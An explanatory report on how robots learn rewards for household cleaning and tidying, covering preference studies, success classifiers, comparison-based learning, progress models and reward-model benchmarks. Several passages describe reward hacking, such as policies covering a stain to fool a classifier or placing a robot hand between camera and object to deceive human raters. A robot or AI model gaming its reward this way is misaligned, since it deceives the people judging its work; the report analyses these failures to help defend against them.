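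TidyBot's scenarios assume that the user follows a rule. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people each arrange six sets of objects in the same virtual pantry, fridge or other storage space. In a comparison of fridges, these people were less consistent from one arrangement to the next than imaginary users who followed fixed rules. The best program put 59 percent of objects where the person had put them. A version of TidyBot matched people's placements for 44 percent of objects, and the method of Abdo and colleagues for 28 percent. The two leading programs and the TidyBot version used a GPT-4 model from 2023, so newer models may do better, but people's inconsistency would still limit them.

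It is hard to say how low that limit is. The six sets contained different objects, so some of the variation may have been a sensible response to what needed storing. People also often kept the same things together but changed the shelf, and the choice of shelf may not matter to them. When 108 other people judged the programs' arrangements, they tolerated most variations. For one type of layout, though, raters said in 27 percent of responses that none of the four programs had matched the user's preferences, and some raters said those preferences were unclear.

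Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *DegustaBot*, tested how much change a person will accept. Their 199 participants set virtual dinner tables, rated how well each matched their preferred arrangement, and rated it again after a program had randomly shifted and rotated it. A change counted as acceptable if the rating fell by less than a fifth of the scale. The share of ratings that met this standard fell from 73 percent for the smallest changes to 33 percent and then 20 percent for larger ones. The 27 percent of ratings that failed it after the smallest changes may reflect real objections to tiny differences, or people's ratings may simply vary. Showing people the same table twice would help to separate these explanations.

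Two people who share a kitchen can also look like one inconsistent person. If one always puts the mugs by the kettle and the other always puts them in the cabinet, a robot that sees only where the mugs end up may conclude that the household has no preference. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a method that considers each user's preferences and reasons separately, then chooses whose preference to follow. The robot can then act, but the other person may still dislike the result.

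### Scoring a finished table

A designer could also try to write down what tidy arrangements have in common. In *TidyFlow*, a study from the robot vacuum maker Roborock, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored tabletops with a fixed formula covering six features, including how well objects line up and whether related objects are together. They then asked people to rank six layouts for each of ten sets of objects, and used 47 of the responses. The formula matched people's rankings on which of two layouts was tidier 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. How good 73 percent is depends on how often two people would agree with each other.

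Agreement was 88 percent for alignment and 86 percent for grouping, but only 50 percent for centring, which is no better than chance. But the formula gives centring twice the weight of grouping, so a robot trained on it could gain more from centring a pile of objects than from putting the pens with the paper. The figures for single features are rough because people rated only two layouts for each of ten tables. The 88 percent for alignment is rounded from 87.5, which may mean only seven pairs out of eight.

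*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) includes cleaning as well as tidying. Participants rate an image of the finished scene from 0 to 10 on how well it matches a stated preference, such as laying everything flat instead of stacking it. The rating can show whether the robot followed the stated preference, but participants can't tell from an image whether a table is sticky, and the preference may not be their own.

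### Whose things, and whose home

Most of these studies are about where an object should go and contain little about whether to keep it. Wrongly discarding an object can do much more harm than misplacing it, because the owner can move a misplaced receipt but may never recover one that went out with the rubbish. *EgoAsk* (2026) treats ownership and emotional value as things a robot needs to know about each user. Agreement among strangers helps little here, because only the owner knows what such objects are worth to them. Abdo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people had strong feelings about robots organising their personal items, which suggested that a robot should ask before deciding where to store them.

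Stated preferences may also differ from what people accept at home. Survey participants can move a pan to the top cabinet with one movement of the mouse, and they don't have to reach for it at breakfast or wait for a robot to put it away. TidyBot took 15 to 20 seconds per object, so 60 stray objects would take it 15 to 20 minutes. People might settle for a clear floor if guests were about to arrive, even if they chose a perfectly sorted room in a survey. They might also tire within a week of a cluttered counter that they accepted in a picture.

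In *My House, My Rules* (2021), 75 people arranged virtual scenes, and the test users among them scored a program's arrangements from 0 to 10 by their own idea of tidiness. The users did not have to live with these arrangements, however. *Lessons Learned from Robotic Vacuum Cleaners Entering in the Home Ecosystem* combines technical tests of seven robot vacuums with observation of nine households. Nine homes are too few to estimate how common a preference is, but visiting researchers can see which messes people clear up and which they leave.

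## How a reward model learns a concept from sensor data

Even if everyone in a household agrees on what a clean kitchen counter looks like, a robot wiping that counter has only sensor readings to go on. Reinforcement learning also requires a number that measures how well the robot is doing. A digital image is a grid of dots, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. A tiny image of 64 by 64 dots already contains 12,288 numbers, and no single one of them is enough to determine whether the counter is clean.

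The stain scores in the measurement studies dealt with this gap using a hand-written rule. A reward model instead learns its rule from examples that people have judged. The model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each example, the training program compares the network's output with the human judgement and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The result depends on which examples people collect and what question they answer about them.

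### Photographs of clean and dirty counters

The simplest reward model is a *success classifier*, which outputs only whether the task is done, usually as a probability. To build one for the counter, someone photographs it in many states and labels each photograph clean or dirty. The network turns each photograph into a probability *p* that the counter is clean, and training reduces this loss:

loss = −log(*p*) for a clean counter, −log(1 − *p*) for a dirty one

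For a clean counter, the loss is about 0.11 if the network outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Robotics teams usually collect the images while an operator controls the robot. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the operator steers the robot through the task and clicks a button when it succeeds, which labels those images as successes and the rest as failures. *HACTS* (2025) applies the same idea to closing a trash bin, with 200 positive examples and about 1,000 negative ones from a front camera and a wrist camera. *PAKT* (2026) uses about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. Its negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a memory module only partly pushed into its slot. For counter cleaning, near misses might be a thin smear, a wet patch, or a stain covered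 by a cloth.

These labels are reliable only if the person can tell from what they see whether the task is done and would give the same answer on another day. In *PAKT*, the labels also depend on when the operator presses the button. Every frame recorded while it is held down counts as a success and every other frame as a failure, so a late press marks some frames of a finished task as failures.

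*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses the logarithm of the probability as the reward, rather than the probability itself. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is −4.6, that of 0.1 is −2.3, and that of 1 is 0, so raising the probability from 1 to 10 percent increases the reward as much as raising it from 10 to 100 percent. The logarithm often rises smoothly as the robot nears its goal, so the robot can learn from its progress before the counter is fully clean.

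### How training finds the classifier's mistakes

A classifier can do well on test photographs and still make a poor reward. Suppose it wrongly labels one in 1,000 frames of dirty counters as clean. Someone who checks it on 200 photographs of dirty counters will probably see no errors. But a robot can produce 50,000 frames during training, and if they all show a dirty counter, about 50 will earn the reward for a clean one. Training then favours whatever led to those frames, so the next 50,000 will contain more wrongly rewarded frames.

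The robot also produces frames unlike any training example, such as those with a gripper right in front of the lens or an arm casting its shadow over the stain, so the network's output for them can be almost anything. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that check robots' work, makes the general point that optimising a policy against a score drives it toward inputs that the checker scores wrongly. Scoring a clean counter as dirty slows learning down, but optimisation doesn't drive the policy toward that error because it brings no reward.

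Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, use the example of a robot vacuum, which never gets direct feedback from the world on whether a room is clean and has to estimate it. Their method, VICE, needs a person to supply only examples of the finished result. The negative examples come from the policy itself, in a repeating cycle:

1. The policy runs for a while, and the program saves the frames.
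2. The classifier trains with the person's pictures as positives and the saved frames as negatives.
3. The policy trains on the updated classifier's output.

If the policy learns to get a high reward by covering the stain with a cloth, the next cycle's negative examples include frames of the covered stain. The reward model then scores those frames lower, so covering the stain no longer earns a high reward.

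This seems to punish success as well, because frames from a robot that really cleans the counter also become negatives. But with equal numbers of positives and negatives, an ideal classifier's output for any kind of image would be:

output = share of the person's pictures ÷ (share of the person's pictures + share of the policy's frames)

If clean counters make up the same share of both sets, the output for them is 0.5. Covered stains never appear in the person's pictures, so the output for them falls toward 0, and cleaning remains a better choice than covering. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, describes VICE as one option and compares it to a generative adversarial network, in which one program makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

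Fu and colleagues compared VICE in simulation with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from random movements. A four-legged robot that started 3 metres from its goal ended at least 2.7 metres away with the fixed classifier and about 0.6 metres away with VICE. A robot arm pushing a cylinder also got much closer to its target with VICE, though in a simple maze the difference was small. Each result is an average of only five runs, but the first two differences are large.

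The cylinder task needed 10,000 examples of success, far more than a household would photograph. No number of negative examples will help if the robot can produce an image that looks just like a clean counter, for instance by pointing its camera at the clean end of a dirty one.

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of pictures by having the robot ask the user questions. At regular intervals, the program picks the new frame that the classifier rates most likely to show success, and the user says whether it does. A training run needs only 25 to 75 answers. With one to four hours of practice, real robots learned to drape cloth over an object, put books on a shelf and push mugs onto a coaster. Asking about the frames where the classifier was least certain, a common choice in other work, did not work very well, because the frames that mislead a policy are the ones the classifier accepts. However,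 the user judges the same image as the classifier, so both could miss a film of grease.

In *PAKT*, the classifier stays frozen during reinforcement learning and relies on near misses collected beforehand. This is simpler and keeps the reward fixed while the policy learns, but someone has to foresee how the policy could fool the classifier. That is easier for a memory slot, where few wrong positions look right, than for a kitchen.

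### Choosing the better of two clips

A yes-or-no label is awkward for a counter that is cleaner than before but still not clean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons instead. A person watches two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one or calls a tie. If the person can't compare them, the program discards the pair. The paper mentions cleaning a table as a task for which it isn't clear how to write a reward, but its experiments used simulated robots and video games.

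The reward model gives each moment of a clip a reward, and the program adds these up. It then predicts the person's choice with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(*R*₁) ÷ (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the summed rewards of the two clips. Suppose the first clip shows the robot soaking up spilt coffee, with a sum of 1.2, and the second shows it pushing the coffee along the counter, with a sum of 0.4. Since exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(0.4) is 1.49, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 3.32 ÷ 4.81, or 69 percent. If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is −log(0.69), or 0.37. If they choose the second, the loss is 1.17, and training changes the rewards more, in favor of the second clip.

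The percentage depends only on the gap between the sums. Sums of 11.2 and 10.4 also give 69 percent, so a model trained this way can rank counters but has no threshold for calling one clean. To decide when to stop wiping, the robot would need something else, such as a success classifier.

The formula also describes a rater who makes random mistakes, and fewer of them when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues adjusted it by assuming that 10 percent of answers are pure guesses, since people slip even on obvious cases. This lowers the 69 percent to 67 and caps predictions at 95 percent. The adjustment does not help with a rater who always prefers the shinier counter, because that error is the same every time and more comparisons only teach the model to reward shine. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, warns that ignoring systematic bias in the rater can lead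 to poor estimates of what the rater wants.

Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Singh and colleagues object that comparing attempts is often harder than labelling success, especially early on, when every attempt may be equally bad. Both claims can hold for a robot learning to clean a counter. Early in training, a rater has little basis for choosing between two clips of the robot waving a dry sponge in the air. Later, the rater may find it easy to rank two nearly clean counters but hard to score them.

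The method needs little human time. People took three to five seconds per comparison, and 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that writing a reward for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

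The comparisons have to continue during training, for much the same reason that VICE keeps updating its classifier. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies became extremely long and repeated the same moves.

### The hand in front of the camera

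OpenAI describes a failure that came from the raters. People watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged its attempts to grasp an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI training, traces the problem to the single camera angle, from which people couldn't judge depth. OpenAI's researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

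The reward model may have correctly predicted which clips people would prefer, since they did prefer those in which the hand seemed to hold the object. More comparisons from the same angle would have reinforced the behavior. The classifier that accepts a shadowed stain is different, because a person looking at that frame could have corrected the error.

OpenAI's account is only a few sentences and an animation, and it omits how often the policy hovered and how many raters it fooled. It is still good evidence that a policy can fool raters without any flaw in the comparison formula. A robot cleaning a counter could hold its sponge between the camera and the stain. A second camera would reveal the stain, but not crumbs that the robot had pushed under the toaster.

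A VLM can also take the rater's place. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a VLM rank three to five images at a time from a simulated robot arm's attempts. They trained the reward model with the Plackett-Luce formula, an existing extension of Bradley-Terry that treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining image. If three images have scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0, the chance of picking the first image is 57 percent and the chance of then picking the second is 60 percent, so the probability of that ranking is 34 percent.

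Unlike a human rater, a vision-language model (VLM) doesn't get tired, and one request can cover several images. But a robot hand that hovers in front of an object without gripping it could mislead either of them, because both judge images from the same camera. The VLM also relies on a written task description, so if a household forgets to mention the greasy hob, the resulting reward model might not account for it.

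### Scoring progress frame by frame

The models described so far learn one task at a time. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a general reward model that takes a video and a written instruction such as "wipe the counter". It outputs a *progress score* from 0 to 1 for every frame, along with a probability that the task is done. Progress scores give a robot feedback during a long job, whereas a success classifier may give none until the end.

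Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a VLM with about four billion weights that can already relate pictures to words. A VLM breaks its input into pieces called tokens and processes them in order. Liang and colleagues insert an extra token after each frame, and small added networks compute the progress score and the success probability from the model's internal state at that token. This state depends only on the current and earlier frames, so the robot can get a score while it is still working. During training, the model can also take a second video followed by another extra token, and another small network uses the state at that token to predict which video carries out the instruction better.

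Training adds up three losses. The *progress loss* uses successful demonstrations and needs no human scoring, because the target is simply the frame number divided by the length of the clip:

target progress at frame *t* = *t* ÷ *T*

Each clip has eight frames, so in a clip of someone wiping up a coffee stain, the target is 0.125 at the first frame, 0.5 at the fourth and 1 at the last. The model spreads its prediction over ten steps between 0 and 1, and the average is the score. The *success loss* has a target of 1 for the last frame and 0 for all the others. Some operators left the camera running after they finished, so the researchers checked ten recordings from each data source to find when the task ended.

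The time-based target assumes that the demonstrator works steadily. Verghese and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* that people in real videos hesitate, pause and do other things in between. If someone needs ten seconds to wipe the counter but takes a ten-second phone call halfway through, the target rises from 0.25 to 0.75 during the call, although the counter is still half clean.

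Verghese and Atkeson instead reward a robot when objects move as they would in a human demonstration, so a pause affects only the reward during the pause. This method suits opening a microwave, one of their tasks, better than wiping, because a stain fades without moving and a sponge can move as demonstrated without removing the stain.

Failed attempts are harder to label than slow ones. Suppose a robot soaks up half the coffee, drags the wet sponge across the clean end of the counter, and then knocks over the sugar. The last frame should not get a progress score of 1, and progress did not rise steadily. A person could score every frame, but this takes a lot of work, and two people might disagree about whether spilling the sugar cancels out the progress made by wiping.

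The *preference loss* gets around this by requiring only a judgement that one video is better than another. Liang and colleagues create these pairs without asking anyone, in several ways:

- They pair a successful video with a failed attempt at the same task, and count the success as better.
- They pair videos of two different tasks and give the model only one of the instructions. The video that matches it is better, and the other gets a progress target of 0 throughout.
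- They play part of a successful video forward and then backward. The original is better, and the targets for the rewound part fall as the frames run back.

Christiano and colleagues' method calculates the predicted choice directly from the rewards. Robometer has a separate output for the comparison, so the comparison affects the progress scores only through the weights that the two outputs share.

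The training data, RBM-1M, contains more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people and simulated robots. It includes many failed attempts, which a model trained only on frame counts could not have used. The mismatched instructions should teach the model to check which object the robot is handling. Even so, *CriticHack* (2026) reports that in a simulated drawer task, Robometer's success test accepted only 73 percent of real successes but 89 percent of failures in which the robot did the requested action to the wrong object. This may be because two randomly chosen tasks usually look very different, while opening the wrong drawer looks almost the same as opening the right one.

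Rewound videos have a similar limit. A video of wiping played backward shows a sponge laying down a coffee stain, which is not how robots usually fail. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) argues that such edited videos don't cover the failures robots produce. In one of its examples, a robot failed to pour out a cup properly and a person scored the attempt 0.4, but Robometer's score climbed to 0.77 as the cup moved. In successful demonstrations, the cup's movement and the pouring nearly always occur together, so training on frame counts does little to make the model distinguish them.

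Some progress also can't be seen in the current image. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, notes that similar images can belong to different stages of a task, depending on what happened earlier. A counter can look the same after a wipe with water as after a wipe with disinfectant. Robometer keeps the first and current frames and samples others in between. If it uses eight evenly spaced frames for a ten-minute cleaning job, they are almost a minute and a half apart and may not show the robot spraying the disinfectant.

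### Turning successes into failures

Most robot videos show successes, because researchers record them for robots to imitate. A reward model trained only on successes could give every training video the top score and always be right. *ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates examples of failure from the successful videos, without filming anything new.

One way to make lower-scoring examples is to keep the video and change the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove gets the top score of 5 with its original instruction. With "place pepper in the shelf", it counts as partial progress because the robot did handle the pepper. With "clean the pot on the stove", it gets a 1. To create these instructions, a vision-language model (VLM) first describes the video in detail, then a language model proposes instructions that would earn lower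 scores. Finally, a VLM rejects pairs that don't make sense. The other method keeps the instruction and cuts the video off before the robot finishes.

The scores follow a five-step scale, which would apply to a coffee stain roughly like this:

| Score | Meaning on the scale | The counter at the end of the video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change | The stain is untouched |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change | The robot has wiped one edge of it |
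| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements not met | Half the stain is left |
| 4 | Nearly complete, with one minor requirement not met | One drop is left |
| 5 | Every requirement met | The counter is clean |

Lee and colleagues chose a scale after testing rewards in a simulator, where robots trained faster on learned progress scores than on a learned yes-or-no reward. Five steps worked about as well as a continuous score, and people can apply them more consistently. The scale still relies on raters agreeing where one score ends and the next begins. One rater may consider the last drop of coffee a minor flaw and give a 4, while another thinks it defeats the purpose and gives a 3.

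The training set has 45,072 examples. Some come from RoboArena, a collection of real robot trials that includes natural failures scored by human evaluators. People checked every example in the test set, but the invented training labels went through only the automatic check, so they can contain the VLM's mistakes.

Adding invented failures to the training data reduced the smaller RoboReward model's average error on the whole test set from 1.45 points to 0.85. On the real trials from RoboArena, the error was about 0.8 points with or without them, so they may not have taught the model much about real failures. The rest of the test set contains failures made by the same two methods as those in the training data, so part of the overall gain comes from practice on the same kind of example.

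Neither method can produce examples of a robot cleaning badly, because a new instruction changes the task and cutting a video early shows good work that stops too soon. A real robot would have to be filmed smearing grease thinly over the whole counter until the stain is hard to see for the data to include that behavior.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues therefore collected failures in four other ways. An operator guided a robot arm through a mistake and had it repeat the movement on camera, a trained policy made its own mistakes, a person failed at the task by hand, and a simulator generated failures from a script. For each task, they collected four failures with the guided arm and 29 in the simulator, because guiding the arm takes more work. People scored the real attempts and could give partial credit, while the simulator scored its own automatically. Automatic labels like these cover only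 what the simulator represents, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a simulator that doesn't model grease would give a greasy counter full marks.

### Touch, force and sound

A dried film of juice can look like bare stone on camera, but it drags on a sponge. A force sensor in the robot's wrist would register the drag, and a touch sensor on its fingertip might detect the stickiness directly. A microphone could pick up grit scraping under the cloth, or a glass breaking outside the camera's view. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding force and touch to progress models, because small physical changes such as a slipping grip often don't show up on video.

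Robots have long used extra sensors to measure success. Singh and colleagues list thermal cameras for tracking liquids and accelerometers for detecting whether a door is open. They regard this as a bottleneck, because each new task needs new equipment and a new rule for interpreting its readings. A reward model removes the need for the rule. A typical wrist sensor outputs six numbers, three for force and three for twisting, and the model can take these as input along with the image.

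The labels must reflect what the new sensor measures. If a rater watches only the video and marks a sticky counter as clean, the network learns to ignore the drag on the sponge, however good the sensor is. The network could learn to use that signal if the rater ran a hand over the counter before labeling it.

Christiano and colleagues faced the same limit when dealing with force. Their simulated robotics tasks normally penalized large forces at the joints, but they removed the penalty because people can't see those forces on video and so could not have expressed a preference about them. Someone watching a robot scrub a counter also can't see how hard it is pressing, and may have no reason to rate it lower until scratches appear.

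## Tests on recorded video: how accurate reward models are

Researchers can test a reward model without running a robot. They collect videos of past attempts, have people score each one or check a proposed score, and run the reward model on the same videos. The gap between the two sets of scores measures the model's accuracy on that footage. Researchers can also compare reward models fairly this way, because every model scores the same attempts.

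RoboRewardBench, the test set that Lee and colleagues released in January 2026, contains 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot. About a third are real trials from RoboArena. The rest come from 22 collections of successful demonstrations, some of which the team turned into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. The model receives a video and an instruction and gives a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The measure of accuracy is the *mean absolute error*:

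mean absolute error = sum of the gaps between the model's scores and the true scores ÷ number of videos

Here is how it would work for five videos of a robot wiping a counter:

| The counter at the end | True score | Model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stain untouched | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| One edge wiped | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Half the stain left | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One drop left | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Clean | 5 | 5 | 0 |

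The gaps add up to 5, so the error is 1.0. A model that was off by one point on every video would have the same error, but it would make a safer reward than this one, which gives a high score for doing nothing. For comparison, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common.

One person checked each test example. The checker saw the proposed score and an explanation of it by GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, then accepted or rejected the example. Lee and colleagues discarded the rejected examples. This removes many wrong labels, but it probably also removes attempts that people would find hard to score. The check also gives no estimate of how often two people would disagree.

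### From 0.67 to 0.40 in nine months

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models in January. Their own RoboReward 8B, which has eight billion weights, had the lowest error, at 0.665 points. Models in the middle of the ranking had errors of about 0.91 points.

GPT-5 mini came second, ahead of the larger GPT-5. It had helped to write and filter the invented failures, which may have given it an advantage. But it also beat GPT-5 on the RoboArena trials, which human evaluators scored, so that advantage probably doesn't fully explain its lead.

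Newer models have overtaken these. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a set of NVIDIA tools for labelling robot videos, reports results for its own reward model and ten general-purpose ones. The table combines some of these results with those from January.

| Model | Reported | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | October 2026 | 0.400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 0.554 |
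| RoboReward 8B | January 2026 | 0.665 |
| Kimi K3 | October 2026 | 0.682 |
| GPT-5 mini | January 2026 | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | October 2026 | 0.780 |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 0.811 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | October 2026 | 0.833 |
| RoboReward 4B | January 2026 | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 0.851 |
| Claude Opus 5 | October 2026 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last of the 22) | January 2026 | 1.607 |

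Flora-Rewarder's lead over GPT-6 Astra comes from partly completed tasks. In one video, a robot was supposed to knock a bottle off a table but only tipped it over. Flora-Rewarder gave the true score of 3, while GPT-6 Astra gave a 1.

Small gaps in this table mean little, because the result also depends on how a team runs the test. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports an error of 1.11 for RoboReward 8B, which would have put it 16th in January instead of first. Reading a continuous score from the same model instead of a whole number lowered the error to 0.72. On the RoboArena videos alone, *Robo2Process* (2026) reports an error of 0.996 for RoboReward 8B, while the original figure was 0.768.

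### Towels, dishes and laundry

RoboRewardBench has no cleaning category, and none of the descriptions of its 23 sources mentions wiping a surface. Seven sources include some tidying, laundry or similar housework, mixed with other tasks. The table shows the January errors on each of these seven.

| Source | Housework it includes | Videos | RoboReward 8B | Best of the 22 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
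| Berkeley Autolab UR5 | Sweeping a cloth | 100 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Roboturk | Flattening laundry | 97 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| CMU Play Fusion | Putting dishes in a sink or dishwasher | 92 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Berkeley Bridge | Sweeping, folding, moving kitchen objects | 100 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Stanford HYDRA | Sorting dishes onto a rack | 91 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Austin VIOLA | Setting a table | 60 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
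| UTokyo xArm Bimanual | Reaching for and unfolding a towel | 71 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

RoboReward 8B's average error across these seven sources is 0.81, worse than its overall 0.665. The towel videos were the only source on which no model had an error below 1. The best model on them, Qwen3-VL 4B, ranked 16th overall. RoboReward 4B, which is the same model further trained on robot videos, had a higher towel error of 1.28. The same training also raised the 8B model's error from 1.09 to 1.39. With only 71 videos these figures are rough, but extra training on robot data evidently does not help with every household task.

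Folding a towel was also the hardest task in a smaller test of failure detection by Liang and colleagues. They used 100 attempts by one type of robot arm at seven tasks. Their model, Robometer, had an average F-score of 0.81, but only 0.58 on towel folding. Success may be harder to judge for a half-folded towel, which can take many shapes, than for a cup that has to be put on a shelf.

### Mistaking failure for success

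Many of the worst errors are scores that are too high. Lee and colleagues describe a video in which a robot fails to grip a drawer's handle and the drawer stays shut. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data, gave it a 5. When the researchers prompted the model to describe the video, it produced a description of the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the true score was 1, but the two RoboReward models gave a 4 and a 5.

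*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found the same tendency in a larger collection of 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. Models leaned towards predicting success when the evidence was ambiguous. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures mostly did worse than general-purpose ones. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, so the results are better evidence about real mistakes than those from a test built mainly from edited successes.

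Part of the problem may be that the instruction suggests the answer. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot's progress at unfolding the shirt. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the picture changed from frame to frame, so any movement would have counted as progress.

Their remedy has two steps. First, a VLM receives a list of the objects in the scene, but not the instruction, and describes what the robot did. Then, in a second request, the model receives the instruction and the description, and states what success would look like before scoring the attempt. This improved the scores of most models they tried, and weaker models gained the most. However, the second step can only use what the description contains, and Memmel and colleagues warn that precise positions and distances are hard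 to put into words. A faint streak of grease might also be hard to describe.

### Ranking attempts in unfamiliar scenes

For reinforcement learning, the order of the scores can matter more than their exact values, because training favours whatever gets the higher reward. Liang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of attempts at the same task:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

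Suppose a robot makes three attempts at wiping a counter: a failure, a sloppy job and a good one. If the model scores them 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, two pairs are in the right order and one is wrong, so tau is 0.33. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a completely reversed one gives −1.

The test set has 976 videos from six scenes at three institutions, and none of the models compared had trained on them. Liang and colleagues report that Robometer improved on earlier models by an average of 14 percent in rank correlation, and by 32 percent in relative terms at separating successful attempts from flawed ones. The 32 percent figure matches a tau of 0.66 for Robometer and 0.50 for RoboReward 4B. If there were no ties, Robometer would have put 83 percent of pairs in the right order and RoboReward 4B 75 percent. The paper's results table gives Robometer a tau of 0.64, which would make the improvement 28 percent.

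Newer models do better on these unfamiliar attempts too. Leng and colleagues report a tau of 0.82 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.72 for Flora-Rewarder on 567 of them. Memmel and colleagues got 0.71 from GPT-6 Astra with their two-step method, which again suggests that results from different teams are hard to compare.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether progress scores rise over time in videos of successful attempts. Robometer's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with elapsed time in the unfamiliar scenes, compared with 0.88 for RoboReward. This is a weak test, because a model that ignored the video and reported only the elapsed time would get a perfect 1.

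Some tests use elapsed time as the correct answer. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to place single frames on an eleven-step scale from 0 to 1. The correct step was how far into the video the frame came. The model chose the exact step 13.9 percent of the time, and its average error was 0.302. If all eleven steps were equally common, always answering 0.5 would give a lower error, of 0.273. It is hard to tell whether the model judged progress badly or elapsed time was a bad measure of it.

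### Mistakes and recoveries

When a robot drops a sponge and picks it up again, its progress should fall and then rise. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this, built from 3,156 recordings of two warehouse-style tasks. In one, a robot turns parcels over to show their labels. In the other, it picks up medicine bottles, shows their codes to a camera and puts them in a basket. People marked the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object, and found mistakes in 263 recordings.

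During a mistake, the true progress score falls as fast as it had been rising, but never below zero. Suppose it has been rising by 2 points a second and stands at 40 out of 100 when the robot drops a bottle. If the mistake lasts five seconds, the score falls to 30, then climbs more steeply to reach the end of that stage on time. This is more realistic than counting frames, but the penalty depends on how long the mistake lasts, not how serious it is, so five seconds of fumbling lowers the score as much as five seconds of spilling bleach.

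Wang and colleagues tested their own model, REMORA, against an earlier model, SARM. REMORA keeps a memory of earlier frames, gives a probability to each level of progress, and chooses the likely level closest to its last estimate. On parcels, its average error was 1.1 points out of 100, compared with 1.8 for SARM. On bottles, its average error was 3.3, compared with 3.5 for SARM, but SARM's scores followed the true order of progress slightly better.

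These errors are a poor measure of how well either model handles mistakes. In the test, only one of the 196 parcel recordings and 25 of the 120 bottle recordings contained a mistake. Mistakes take up only about 3 percent of the task frames in the full set of bottle recordings, so a model could miss nearly all of them and still have a low average error. Every recording also ends in success, so the test has no examples of a robot failing to recover from a mistake. Both models had trained on the same two tasks, so the results do not show how well they would do on a new one.

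### How an average hides a smear

Any overall accuracy figure is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = sum over all types of attempt of (share of the videos × accuracy on that type)

Suppose a team tests a success classifier on 1,000 videos of a robot wiping a kitchen counter. The classifier is right about almost everything except grease that the robot has spread into a thin film.

| Type of attempt | Share of test videos | Accuracy | Contribution to the average |
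|---|---|---|---|
| Counter clean | 50% | 95% | 47.5 |
| Stain untouched | 30% | 98% | 29.4 |
| Half the stain left | 15% | 90% | 13.5 |
| Grease smeared thin | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

The overall accuracy is 90.9 percent. Raising the accuracy on smears from 10 to 90 percent would add only four points, so a team that watches the overall figure has little reason to work on them. But if a robot trains on this classifier and starts smearing, smears become a larger share of what the classifier judges. With 60 percent smears, 20 percent clean counters and 10 percent of each other type, its accuracy falls to 43.8 percent. In the training runs of *CriticHack*, the share of one kind of wrongly rewarded failure grew in this way.

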